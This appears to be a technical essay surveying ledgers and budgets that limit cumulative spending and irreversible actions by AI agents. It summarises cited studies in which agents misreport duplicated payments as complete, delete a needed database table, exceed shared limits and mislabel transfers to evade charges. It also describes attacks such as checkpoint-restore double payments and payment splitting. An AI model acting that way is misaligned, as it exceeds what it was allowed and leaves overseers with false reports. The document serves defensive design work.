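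*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the legal side of this problem with a hypothetical householder who lets an AI assistant improve the home's internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies, and the house ends up using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. When the householder investigates three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear which agent was responsible or even how many there were.

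Arbel and colleagues distinguish two forms of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting entities with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise an agent directly. They argue that the law needs both, because even a careful owner cannot foresee or monitor everything an agent does.

For a cumulative limit, thin identity is usually enough. The ledger must show whose money the seventeen copies are spending, but all their spending can be charged to the householder without anyone deciding whether they are one agent or seventeen. Thick identity becomes useful if the householder wants to give each agent its own allowance. Even then, a reliable record of copies and handovers would be enough, without establishing the agents' goals. Arbel and colleagues point out that starting a new AI instance is far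 easier than stealing a human identity or creating a company. This favours accounts that ultimately belong to a person or an organisation.

One proposal is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and make contracts, and its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. The proposal also includes a registry. An account in the A-corp's name would remain when any agent working for it was restarted or replaced. But people already hide behind layers of subsidiaries, and an owner with five A-corps could have five balances unless the ledger also totaled them by owner.

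Arbel and colleagues predict that competition for resources will turn A-corps into coherent agents that respond to legal penalties, but the market they describe doesn't yet exist. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has instead argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, saying they would mainly serve criminals. A spending ledger needs only the more modest part of the A-corp proposal, an identifiable owner behind each account.

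Registries can record ownership, descent or both. The one in *MAGIQ* links each agent to a user but doesn't record whether two agents are copies. Zhu and Wang's registry records descent, but their prototype doesn't verify who is responsible for a root agent. A company that wanted to limit an agent and all its copies would need both kinds of information. Payment services and other tools would also have to refuse unregistered agents, since the limit wouldn't cover them.

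### The privacy cost of a lasting identity

The identity that lets a ledger add up an agent's actions also lets someone compile a history of its user. In *MAGIQ*, the Provider cannot read the messages between agents, but it handles every request for contact and can infer who deals with whom. The design is meant to reduce what the Provider learns, but *MAGIQ* doesn't analyze how much information still leaks. A ledger that covered a person's agents across shops, banks and clinics could reveal far more. The recipients' names and the amounts alone might suggest an illness or a political affiliation.

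Tying agents to their users gives people harmed by an agent a better chance of finding someone who can answer for it. *MAGIQ* ties each message to the agent that sent it and to that agent's user. If a malicious agent tricks another into writing part of an attack program, the second agent's owner can prove where the request came from. Voluntary identification probably won't provide this protection reliably. Arbel and colleagues observe that even well-meaning users have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, since they could be liable for an agent's mistakes.

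The case for a lasting public identity is strongest when agents can cause serious losses to strangers, and weak when a company only wants to control its own spending. The company with the purchasing agent issues all the accounts itself, so it can track spending by lineage in a private ledger, and the paper supplier doesn't need to know which version of the agent placed the order.

For dealings between strangers, a ledger could use account numbers instead of names. A separate body would record who holds each number and ensure that nobody gets a second one. This would hide people's names from most services, but the separate body would hold very sensitive records. A limit across several services would also require all of them to recognise the same number, which would let them combine what they know about the person behind it.

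## Recording each use so that it counts once

Suppose the purchasing agent has 100 dollars left for the month and two of its sessions are running. Each has found a 100-dollar printer part. One session reads the balance and starts to order. Before the ledger records that order, the other session reads the same balance and orders too. The company has overspent by 100 dollars, although both sessions checked the ledger and charged the right account.

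The problem is the gap between reading the balance and reducing it. With agents, this gap can last many seconds because the model has to produce its next step and the supplier has to respond. A faster ledger only shortens the gap. To eliminate it, the ledger has to check the balance and set the money aside in one indivisible step. Each session sends a request to reserve, say, 100 dollars if at least 100 remain, and the ledger finishes one request before it starts the next. If two sessions request the last 100 dollars, the ledger grants the first request it processes and refuses the other.

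If R is the total of all reservations still open, the test for a cumulative limit becomes

U + R + a ≤ B,

and the ledger adds a to R in the same step as the test. After the purchase, it moves the actual price from R to U and releases any remainder.

Khan (2026) compared the two methods in *Token Budgets*. Three agents ran at once under a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A model call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69. When the software checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost afterwards, the agents overspent in all 30 trials. When it reserved the cost under a lock, they never overspent. Khan had set the model to answer with as little randomness as possible, so the trials were nearly identical. They show that recording the cost after the call can lead to overspending, but don't measure how often this would happen elsewhere.

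Showing agents the balance is less effective than enforcing the limit. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a shared limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five when the agents could see the live count. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, no run exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task didn't fall. Five runs is a small sample, but the result is plausible because each agent had good reasons for its own commands and none was responsible for the total.

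### Charging before or after the action

A system that charges after the action can overspend even with a single session. It permits a call whenever the recorded spending is below the limit B, and gets the price only when the call returns. If no call costs more than m and at most n calls run at once, the total can reach almost B + n × m. A company may accept this excess if m is two cents, but probably not if m is 500 dollars. Khan tested two tools that charge after each call, as some commercial gateways do. Both exceeded the limit in all 30 runs, while a program that reserved the cost before each call never did.

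Reserving can tie up more of the budget than an action uses, because the ledger must set aside the most that the action could cost. This maximum is easy to calculate for parts of the action with a fixed price, but the price of a model call depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows beforehand. *Concordat* limits the uncertainty by capping the length of the model's next response at the number of tokens left in the budget. Khan's default estimator reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. A more exact method brought this ratio close to 1 but delayed each call by one to two seconds.

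Other sessions can't use the money while the ledger holds it. In Khan's test with the lock, each agent had to reserve 31 units for a call that cost 23, so only one of the three agents could start, although the budget would have covered two calls.

Sometimes the ledger can't settle a reservation because nobody knows whether the action happened. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, releases the reservation if the operation certainly never started. If the outcome remains ambiguous and no better measurement exists, it charges the full reserved amount. This may count money that nobody spent, but releasing every unresolved reservation after an hour would be riskier, because it would sometimes give the agent back money it had already spent.

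Charging the full amount keeps the total safe, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should place the order again, or whether the ledger should record a second order as a new use or a retry of the first.

### One approval and two transfers

CapLease, the system in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, distinguishes retries from new uses. In the paper's main example of the problem, a user confirms once that an agent may transfer 500 dollars. An issuing service gives the agent a single-use token, and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent then requests an equivalent transfer. The issuer has recorded only that the agent used the old token, so it issues a new one, and another 500 dollars leave the account.

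The agent used each token only once but reused the user's approval, which the issuer had not recorded separately from the token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* calls this "semantic replay", meaning that an approval takes effect more often than its budget allows, even if each token works only once.

CapLease therefore keeps a record of the approval itself. It begins with the identity of the action,

σ = (user, operation, arguments, resource).

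For the transfer, σ contains the person who asked for it, the fact that it is a transfer, details such as the amount and the payee, and the account concerned. CapLease combines this with the user's confirmation e and a budget b, the number of times the action may happen:

α = (σ, e, b).

Each confirmation has its own identifier because a user may want to send the same person 500 dollars twice. Two identical transfers with two confirmations are two approved actions, but with only one confirmation and a budget of 1, the second request must be a retry. A user who approves five identical payments at once creates one record with five slots.

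The record also specifies which agent may use the approval, in which session and for which task, and which versions of the policy and the tool's description apply. These details restrict the use of the approval but aren't part of its identity. The ledger accepts only one record for each combination of σ and e. When a new session requests the same transfer under the same confirmation, the ledger returns the existing record with whatever budget remains, rather than creating a new authorization. To let that session finish an interrupted transfer, the system must update or narrow the existing record or ask the user for a new confirmation.

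The same principle applies to delegation. An agent can give a sub-agent a narrower version of its approval, but doing so consumes or reserves part of the parent agent's budget, so the two agents can't both make the transfer.

### From issued to committed

Each budget slot passes through three states. It starts as "issued", meaning the approval exists but hasn't been used. Before contacting the bank, the agent's software sends the ledger a request to change the slot to "prepared". This change is indivisible, so if eight sessions attempt it at once, only one succeeds.

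At this point the ledger also creates an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the receiving service performs the action only once. CapLease computes it as

k = H(record, slot, tool),

where H is a hash function and the inputs are the identifiers of the record and the slot and the name of the tool. The software sends k to the bank with the transfer. When a receipt with the same key comes back, the ledger changes the slot to committed.

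If the acknowledgement gets lost, the slot stays prepared. The recovery software can't determine whether the transfer happened, so it sends the request again with the same key. The bank returns the earlier result if it finds the key in its records, and makes the transfer if it never received the first request. In both cases, 500 dollars leave the account once.

The prepared state is necessary because the ledger and the bank can't update their records in a single transaction. If the ledger used only "unused" and "used", a crash could lead the agent to make an approved payment twice or not at all. The prepared state also sets the deadline for withdrawing an approval. A revocation prevents the transfer only if it reaches the ledger before the slot becomes prepared. After that, recovery continues with the existing key.

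### Three bounds

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* states its guarantee as three bounds for each authorization α:

N_issue ≤ b, N_admit ≤ b, N_effect ≤ b.

N_issue is the number of slots the ledger makes available, N_admit is the number it allows to proceed to execution, and N_effect is the number of times the action happens in the outside world. For the 500-dollar transfer, each must be at most 1.

The bound on issued slots holds if the ledger treats equivalent requests as the same action and never loses or reverts an entry, and if nobody can forge a user's identity. Each confirmation must also keep the same identifier. If the software shows the same prompt again after a crash and records the user's click as a new event, one decision counts as two approvals.

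The bound on admitted uses also holds only if the change from issued to prepared is indivisible. Otherwise, two sessions could both find the slot unused, as in the case of the two printer parts.

The bound on effects also assumes that the receiving service honours the key. The company can't guarantee this by improving its own ledger. If the bank ignores k, the ledger still admits the transfer only once, but a retry after a lost acknowledgement can move the money again.

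The paper also describes Server Ledger, a counterpart to CapLease. CapLease gives the agent's software a signed copy of the approval record, while Server Ledger gives it only a reference and keeps the contents on the server. Both use the same stored records and state changes and have the same bounds, so the protection comes from the stored record. The signed copy is useful when separate parts of a system need to inspect what the user approved.

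### How CapLease performed in tests

The experimenters tested how often agents repeat requests, using three families of models and 282 high-risk actions. They combined each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 trajectories. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of them. The rate was 58 per cent after lost acknowledgements, 46 per cent after timeouts, 31 per cent after ambiguous results and 24 per cent after delegation or a restart. Every trajectory had an uncertain outcome, so these figures don't show how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use.

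A system with single-use tokens rejected every old token but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests, while CapLease and Server Ledger issued none.

The paper also compares CapLease with four systems that control what agents may do. Progent checks tool calls against programmable policies and, as Zhou and Zhang note, requires approval before those policies can expand. PACT tracks where each argument of a call came from and what authority it carries. AIRGuard checks authority just before execution. SUDP uses a single-use grant to tie the user's approval to one exact operation, which a custodian holding the credentials performs. The table gives the share of 282 test workflows in which each kind of failure got through.

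| System | Unauthorised first action | Altered details | New token for an old approval | Same token or grant used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease without an upstream check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an upstream check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
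| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard failed in the last two columns, as expected, because they decide whether an action is allowed but don't count how often it happens. SUDP is a more informative comparison because it enforces single use. It blocked repeated use of the same grant, but issued a new grant when the agent proposed the action again under the same confirmation. On its own, CapLease let through every unauthorised first action because it relies on another component to decide what the agent may do.

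The experimenters also tested budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10. Agents never exceeded the budget in 7,896 cases, and they could still use all of it when they were entitled to. The experimenters then killed and restarted the software under 12,000 schedules, which covered 12 points of failure. No used approval became available again, and no action happened twice, as long as the receiving service honoured the key. Duplicates occurred when the service ignored keys, as the theory predicts.

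The extra checks took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with a model call. Refusals had a larger effect on the agents' work, because even a correct refusal can leave the user's task unfinished. In 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed only 9 without structured feedback about the refusal, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to make a new plan.

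### What the ledger takes on trust

CapLease relies on accurate descriptions of the tools. When the experimenters marked tools that change the outside world as read-only, unsafe actions got past the upstream check in 9,302 of 9,584 cases, or 97 per cent. When they labelled outside content as if it carried the user's authority, the figure was 94 per cent. With accurate labels, no unsafe actions got past the check. Signing the descriptions doesn't solve this problem, because a signature protects a description from tampering but can't show that it was correct when signed.

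The ledger also has to recognise equivalent actions. Two requests for the same payment might write the amount as "500" and "500.00", or one might name the payee while the other gives an account number. CapLease uses separate rules for each tool to convert such variants into a standard form. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls, these rules reduced the share of unmatched pairs from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent. They did not match any of the 324 pairs of calls with different effects.

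These figures cover 27 high-risk tools, and someone has to write rules for each new tool. If the rules miss a match, the ledger treats the retry as a new action that needs its own confirmation. A user who doesn't know that the first transfer succeeded may well confirm the retry.

### Checking before a retry

An agent could avoid some duplicates without a key by checking whether its first attempt had worked. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in a simulated environment with services for payments, email and other tasks. When an action succeeded but its acknowledgement was lost, six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of cases, because they usually checked first. This rate is not directly comparable with the 58 per cent in the CapLease tests, which counted proposals to repeat an action. Li counted duplicate effects, and the agents had explicit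 instructions to act exactly once.

The same models did much worse when checking couldn't show what had happened to the request. They duplicated the action in 56 per cent of cases when the original request was still on its way, and in 74 per cent when the network delivered a request twice. In the second case, the agent receives no error, so it has no reason to check.

Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a payment request times out. Either the network lost it, or it will arrive after a delay δ. Until it arrives, every check shows no payment in either case. An agent that would complete the task in the first case has to resend the request within some time T. If records take time λ to become visible and δ is longer than T + λ, the agent will also resend it in the second case, and both payments will go through.

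Waiting longer before checking works if the maximum delay is known. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one action in 99 per cent of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour brought the figure to only 84 per cent, and the average task took about 50 simulated minutes. With idempotency keys that software attached automatically, the figure was 94 per cent and tasks took a minute and a half.

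### Who chooses the key

Li found that making keys available for every action that needed one reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. In the original environment, only 2 of 11 such actions accepted a key, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. A key prevents duplicates only if the agent reuses it when retrying. None of 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, while both retries with a new key did. Even adding "-retry1" to the old key can remove the protection.

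Models can also choose the wrong key because of its description. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. A stronger model may avoid the mistake, but it is safer to have software attach the key than to let the model choose it.

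The software then needs a rule for producing the key. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from the agent's identifier, the type and content of the action, and the period in which it happens. This method needs no record of approvals, but the key changes if the agent restarts under a new identifier, words the request differently or retries in the next period. Two identical purchases that the user wants could also share a key if they fall in the same period, and the service would then drop one. CapLease avoids these errors because its key comes from the stored approval, as long as it matches the retry to the right record.

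An agent's own report cannot replace a receipt. When an agent in Li's main experiment caused a duplicate, it reported the task as complete 90 per cent of the time. A ledger that relied on these reports would count one purchase where the company had paid for two.

### Agents restored from a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's working state that let it resume from an earlier point in its task after an error. Restoring a checkpoint is different from rolling the agent's software back to an older version. The agent loses its record of everything since the checkpoint, but the payments it has made since then remain.

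*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that transfers 500 dollars to a payee, Bob, and gives the transfer a random reference number. Bob also runs the service that confirms receipts, and he makes it return a faulty response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent retries with a different reference number, so the bank treats the request as new and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total. The bank's duplicate protection works as designed, but it assumes that a retry will carry the same number.

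In an experiment with one model and a simulated bank, the restored agent repeated the payment in all 10 trials, but it never did so without a restore. The sample is small, but Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of repeated or misplaced effects in every one, including duplicate emails and charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

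Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In another example from *ACRFence*, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out with a single-use token. An employee then restores the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. A server that checks only the token's signature accepts the token again, as happened in both trials. Servers that kept a record of used tokens rejected every attempt to reuse one.

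ACRFence, the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps a record, outside the agent, of every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with this record. If the new call has the same meaning as an old one, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action. If it differs in substance, for example because it would pay someone else, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. If the agent is about to reuse an old token, ACRFence warns it before the call.

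With a language model, people don't have to write rules for each tool, as they do with CapLease, but the model can misjudge a call, and an attacker might deceive it. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but have not yet built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often such errors would occur. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which specifies what agents should be able to rely on after resuming from a checkpoint, describes a recovery tool that takes a similar approach.

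A ledger like CapLease's could stop Bob's second payment if its rules did not use the reference number to tell one action from another. The restore would also have to leave the ledger unchanged. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a widely used program for storing credentials, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a saved copy of the database. A company that restores its ledger together with its agents would bring back used approvals in the same way.

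### One approval and many approvals

CapLease limits repeated use of one approval but doesn't add up separate approvals. If a user confirms a new 500-dollar transfer in every session, the ledger creates a valid record each time. All three bounds hold, but the total transferred grows with the number of sessions.

Other single-use approvals share this limitation. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) notes that in 2025 and 2026 several groups specified or built approvals that each cover one exact action. For example, a specification from Microsoft makes each approval expire when the agent uses it, and doesn't accept a language model's output as a human's approval. These rules make each approval more reliable, but the agent's total authority still depends on how many approvals people give.

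To limit the total as well, the ledger could reserve 500 dollars from the monthly balance in the same indivisible step that changes the slot from issued to prepared. The transfer would then need both an unused approval and enough money, and a retry with the same key would not reserve the money again. The ledger would also need a rule for releasing the money when the bank definitely refuses a transfer. In CapLease's published design, a prepared slot can only stay prepared or become committed, so the 500 dollars would otherwise remain reserved.

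## What each action costs and when the balance refills

A ledger that records every use exactly once still has to deduct the right amount. For a purchase, the price is an imperfect guide, because the company may recover most of its money from one mistaken purchase and nothing from another at the same price. Many harmful actions, such as deleting a customer database, have no price.

Counting actions avoids having to weight them, but a cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract, two of Mohammadi's examples, would each count as one. A limit of 20 actions a week would allow 20 signed contracts but block a 21st draft order. Lowering the limit to one action a week would reduce the danger from contracts but prevent the agent from doing its ordinary work.

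### What a ledger can add up

Counts work well when uses are interchangeable, such as calls to one service at a fixed price. Otherwise, a designer might give riskier actions more points. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), which describes a method for restricting an agent's tools, assigns 0 points to reading, 1 to changes that the user can reverse and 4 to irreversible actions such as transferring funds. It explains that the 4 has no special significance, since only the order and a large enough gap matter. Those are enough for comparing two plans, but a running total also depends on the exact values. A budget of 20 points would permit five transfers at 4 points each but only two at 10, although the ranking of actions would be the same.

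*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents, in which each action gets a score between 0 and 1 and the scores are added up. When an agent's total reaches the budget set by its commander, the agent pauses until a human authorises it to continue. In a worked example, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5 and a shared budget of 25, so they cannot all use their full individual budgets. The total is easy to compute, but it means little unless ten actions that score 0.1 do about as much harm as one that scores 1.

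Residual loss is the loss that remains after the company has undone an action as far as it can. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which examines how agents can change course during a task, sorts actions into four classes by what it would take to undo them. Some actions change nothing in the outside world, some can be reversed exactly, some can only be compensated for at a cost, such as returning goods and paying a fee, and some can't be compensated for at all. If a supplier takes back a 10,000-dollar order for a fee of 1,500 dollars, the residual loss is 1,500 dollars. Cancelling a draft leaves no residual loss, but a contract with no exit clause may cost the company everything it still owes.

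Some harms, such as a leak of medical records, are hard to express in money. They can have separate accounts, so that an agent can't use its allowance for one kind of harm on another. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, sets separate budgets for tool calls, text processed, time and the risk of a change that violates policy, so finishing quickly doesn't allow an agent to make riskier changes.

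Combining everything in one account can also hide the most important failures. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested a filter for the fields of an agent's tool calls, with an error budget of 10 per cent across all fields. Only 2.9 per cent of the fields violated the rules, but the filter let through every field that the attackers targeted. When each field had a separate limit, the filter let through none of the targeted fields.

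### Prices relative to a safer action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows a pricing method from insurance. For each action that affects the outside world, a contract names a safe default, a less consequential action that preserves the agent's intention. Instead of paying an invoice, for example, the agent could draft the payment for approval. The price of an action is

c = ρ(L_action) − ρ(L_default),

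where L is the uncertain loss and ρ converts the range of possible losses into one cautious figure. The contract fixes the safe default in advance. Otherwise, an operator could choose a risky default to make the action look cheap by comparison.

Chen sorts actions into seven classes, and each action uses up part of a budget measured in "reserve units". In the database tests, deleting a whole table used about 6,400 units. In one live test, three models were told to remove a table that appeared unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500 units, the system blocked the deletion in every run. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two. A budget limits the total but does not prevent a single disastrous action that fits within it. Preventing that requires a separate, smaller budget for destructive actions, or a ceiling that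 applies however much budget remains.

Three of Chen's classes cost nothing: reading, adding data and small payments. This created a loophole. A 500-dollar refund cost 675 units, and the system refused it because the budget was 500. But ten 50-dollar coupons cost nothing, because each one counted as a small payment. Chen closed the loophole by pricing the customer's running total E instead of each payment separately:

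Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0).

Each new payment costs the increase in Φ that it causes. The first coupon is still free, and the other nine cost 75 units each, for the same total of 675. A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), proves that the combined charge is the same however the total is split. If several payments raise the total from E₀ to E_T, the intermediate values of Φ cancel and the charges add up to Φ(E_T) − Φ(E₀).

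The proof covers only payments that the system adds together. Chen notes that it doesn't automatically prevent someone from splitting payments across sessions. If E resets to zero each session, ten sessions can each issue one free coupon. A persistent ledger has to store the running total E as well as the charges, because all ten charges would be zero. Chen's remedies include adding up payments over a rolling period and across accounts under common control.

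Even with the corrected formula, a budget of 500 units would allow seven coupons, worth 350 dollars in total, before the system refused the eighth. Chen's revised system calculates how many units the whole set would use before issuing the first coupon, and refuses them all. To do this, it must identify which payments belong together, which may not be possible when they come from separate sessions.

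### The Irreversibility Budget

*The Irreversibility Budget*, by Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, applies residual loss to an account shared by many agents. The charge for an action e is c_γ(e), the γ-quantile of its residual loss. With γ at 0.95, the loss stays at or below the charge 95 per cent of the time. In the paper's simulation, the company recovers 75 per cent of a purchase's value on average, but the amount varies, and the charge at this setting is 52 per cent of the value. A 10,000-dollar order therefore causes an average loss of 2,500 dollars but uses 5,200 dollars of the budget.

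The system checks this charge against the accounts of the agent, the workflow and the tenant (the organisation that owns them). The reservation algorithm works as follows.

1. It takes the proposed action and the list of accounts that the action draws on.
2. It obtains the charge c from a trusted pricing service, never from the agent.
3. It begins an indivisible step, so that no other request can change the balances in the meantime.
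4. For each account, it adds the reserved amount, the amount already committed and c. If the sum exceeds that account's budget, it refuses the action and stops.
5. If every account has enough left, it adds c to the reserved amount in each one.
6. It returns an identifier for the reservation, which the software later uses to confirm or cancel it.

Suppose an agent with 20,000 dollars left places the 10,000-dollar order in a workflow with 60,000 left, but the tenant has only 4,000 left. The algorithm refuses the order at step 4. It checks every account before changing any, so no money is left reserved in the agent's or the workflow's account.

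A trusted registry determines the type of each action from evidence such as the tool's identity and the service it contacts, so the agent can't reduce the amount deducted by describing a final payment as refundable. If the registry can't identify the type, the system deducts the largest amount set for any matching type.

A quantile can leave out a rare, large loss that becomes likely when an action is repeated. For example, a deletion might do no harm 96 per cent of the time and cause a loss of one million dollars otherwise. Its 95 per cent quantile is zero, so the ledger would permit it any number of times. After 100 sessions, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 98 per cent if the outcomes were independent. Mohammadi acknowledges that the design doesn't depend on quantiles and mentions expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, as an alternative.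 For the deletion, the expected shortfall is 800,000 dollars.

### Fifty purchasing agents

The simulation had 50 agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order and a limit on how often it could order. The tenant would tolerate a total residual loss of $250,000 in a trading day. For 50 of the 1,000 time steps, an alert about rising prices made each agent 100 times as likely to propose an order. On average, these rates produce about 24 proposals over the 950 calm steps and 125 over the 50 alert steps.

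With only the local checks, the agents exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared budget of 250,000 dollars, they never exceeded it. Since 300 runs can't rule out rare failures, Mohammadi gives an upper bound of 1.3 per cent on the probability of an overrun. The local checks were sufficient for ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The shared budget kept losses at about 0.48 times the tolerance for all fleet sizes.

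The ledger charges 52 per cent of an order's value, well above the average loss of 25 per cent, so a full budget of 250,000 dollars corresponds to losses of about 120,000. A larger budget permits more purchases but leaves less room for error. Overruns became more frequent once the budget exceeded 1.5 times the tolerance, and at twice the tolerance they occurred in 33 per cent of runs.

An attacker got 1.5 million dollars past the local checks by splitting the transfer into smaller orders, which raised total losses to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through 459,000 dollars however finely the attacker split the transfer, because the charge depended on the value transferred, not the number of orders. The attacker could still take a large part of the budget from everyone else. Also limiting each agent to 5 per cent of the budget reduced the amount to 200,000 dollars, even with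 40 agents working together.

Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which halts all agents once their observed losses reach the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker observed them immediately, but reached 2.2 times the tolerance with a delay of 50 time steps. Reserving the charge before the action avoids this problem.

### Work that the budget refuses

With a budget equal to the tolerance, the system permitted all routine orders before the alert but only 14 per cent of those during it. With half that budget, it still permitted 93 per cent of the routine orders. The limit disrupted routine orders more after the alert, when the budget was empty and they had to wait for a refill unless somebody approved an exception.

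One workflow completed only 48 per cent of its usual work when a rogue workflow drew on the same account. Limiting each workflow to 60 per cent of the tenant's budget raised this to 89 per cent, while the limit for the whole tenant still held.

On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, charging by residual loss let the agents execute 1.8 times as much value as capping total prices. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the two kinds of purchase were more alike. If the company can recover about the same share of every purchase, estimating residual losses may not be worth the extra work.

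### Wrong prices and correlated losses

The ledger guarantees a limit on charges, so it limits actual losses only if the charges are accurate. When Mohammadi halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 per cent of runs, and nothing in the ledger revealed the problem. Quadrupling them kept losses low but allowed only 5 per cent of the proposed value through. Overcharging is easier to notice, since people complain when their orders don't go through. Wrong labels were more damaging than wrong charges. When colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, they moved 1 million dollars, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77 per cent of runs.

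Even when the charge for each order is right on its own, the total can be too low if one event affects many orders. If a supplier goes bankrupt, for instance, the company may be unable to return any of its recent purchases. Mohammadi simulated such an event by reducing the average recovery during the alert from 75 to 25 per cent. Each of those orders then lost 75 per cent of its value on average, although the ledger charged only 52 per cent. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of runs.

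Raising the charges during the alert solved the problem only if the system detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of 5 time steps, overruns still occurred in 39 per cent of runs, and a delay of 10 was no better than leaving the charges alone. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) instead has the system estimate, at each step, the risk of an unusually high total cost for the whole workflow and compare this with the remaining budget. If the estimate is too high, the system looks for another action. The estimate can account for common causes only if its data include cases in which several things went wrong together.

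### From many agents to many sessions

The simulation models many agents acting at once, whereas a company may worry more about one agent running in many sessions. The ledger adds up charges the same way regardless of which agent or session made the request. The limit on total charges therefore applies to both cases, as do the lessons about splitting and wrong prices.

The factors of 2.4 and 48 do not apply to one agent working across sessions, because they depend on how many agents respond to the alert and how much they buy. For one agent, the overrun depends on the number of sessions and what it does in each. The circuit breaker might work better if sessions are hours apart, because the company could see the loss from one session before the next begins. It would still fail for losses that take months to appear.

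Correlation may be just as serious for a single agent, which brings the same model and instructions, and perhaps the same false memory entry, to every session. To test whether agents behave alike, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one, across 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, the task largely determined which outside actions they took. Mohammadi treats these attempts as a group of agents, but they equally resemble one agent restarting the same task. In the other benchmark, agents working on different tasks encountered the same malicious instruction, and on average 84 per cent of them took the same outside action. These results support the assumption that agents act alike, but they don't show that the company's chances of recovering its money fall at the same time.

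The main simulation also covers only one budget period. Sessions can repeat for months, so the total depends heavily on how the budget refills.

### Three ways to refill a budget

The simplest rule is a fixed window, in which the ledger keeps one total for the day and resets it to zero at midnight. Under a daily limit of 250,000 dollars, an agent can use 250,000 at 23:59 and another 250,000 at 00:01, or 500,000 dollars in two minutes. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) describes this as the main weakness of fixed windows. An agent can exploit it without planning to, because one that keeps trying near midnight will soon have a full balance. In Chen's live tests, models made an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals for costly actions after the first refusal.

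Some payment cards limit spending over fixed windows. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes daily, weekly and monthly limits for cards that companies issue through Stripe, a payments firm. Each period starts at midnight UTC, which is late afternoon in California. Unless the company sets its own limit, a new card has a limit of 500 dollars a day, which allows up to 1,000 dollars of spending around the reset. Spending totals can lag behind purchases by up to 30 seconds, and tips or fees added later can push spending over the limit. Replacing the card doesn't refill the budget, because the limit carries over to the new card.

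A rolling window prevents an agent from using its full budget just before midnight and again just after. For each request, the ledger adds the new charge to those from the preceding 24 hours and permits the request only if the total stays within 250,000 dollars. Each charge stops counting once it is 24 hours old, so an agent that uses its full budget at 23:59 gets none of it back until 23:59 the next day.

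This requires the ledger to store the time of every charge. Guan calculates that a service with a million users, each allowed 100 requests per window, would need 800 megabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for fixed windows. The extra storage matters for a busy web service but hardly for purchases, since the company has to keep a record of each purchase anyway.

A token bucket refills continuously. The bucket starts with a capacity C and gains r dollars of budget per day, but never holds more than C. Each action removes its charge, and the ledger refuses an action that costs more than the bucket contains. At the start of any period of T days, the bucket holds at most C, and at most rT flows in during the period. The agent can therefore use no more than

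C + rT.

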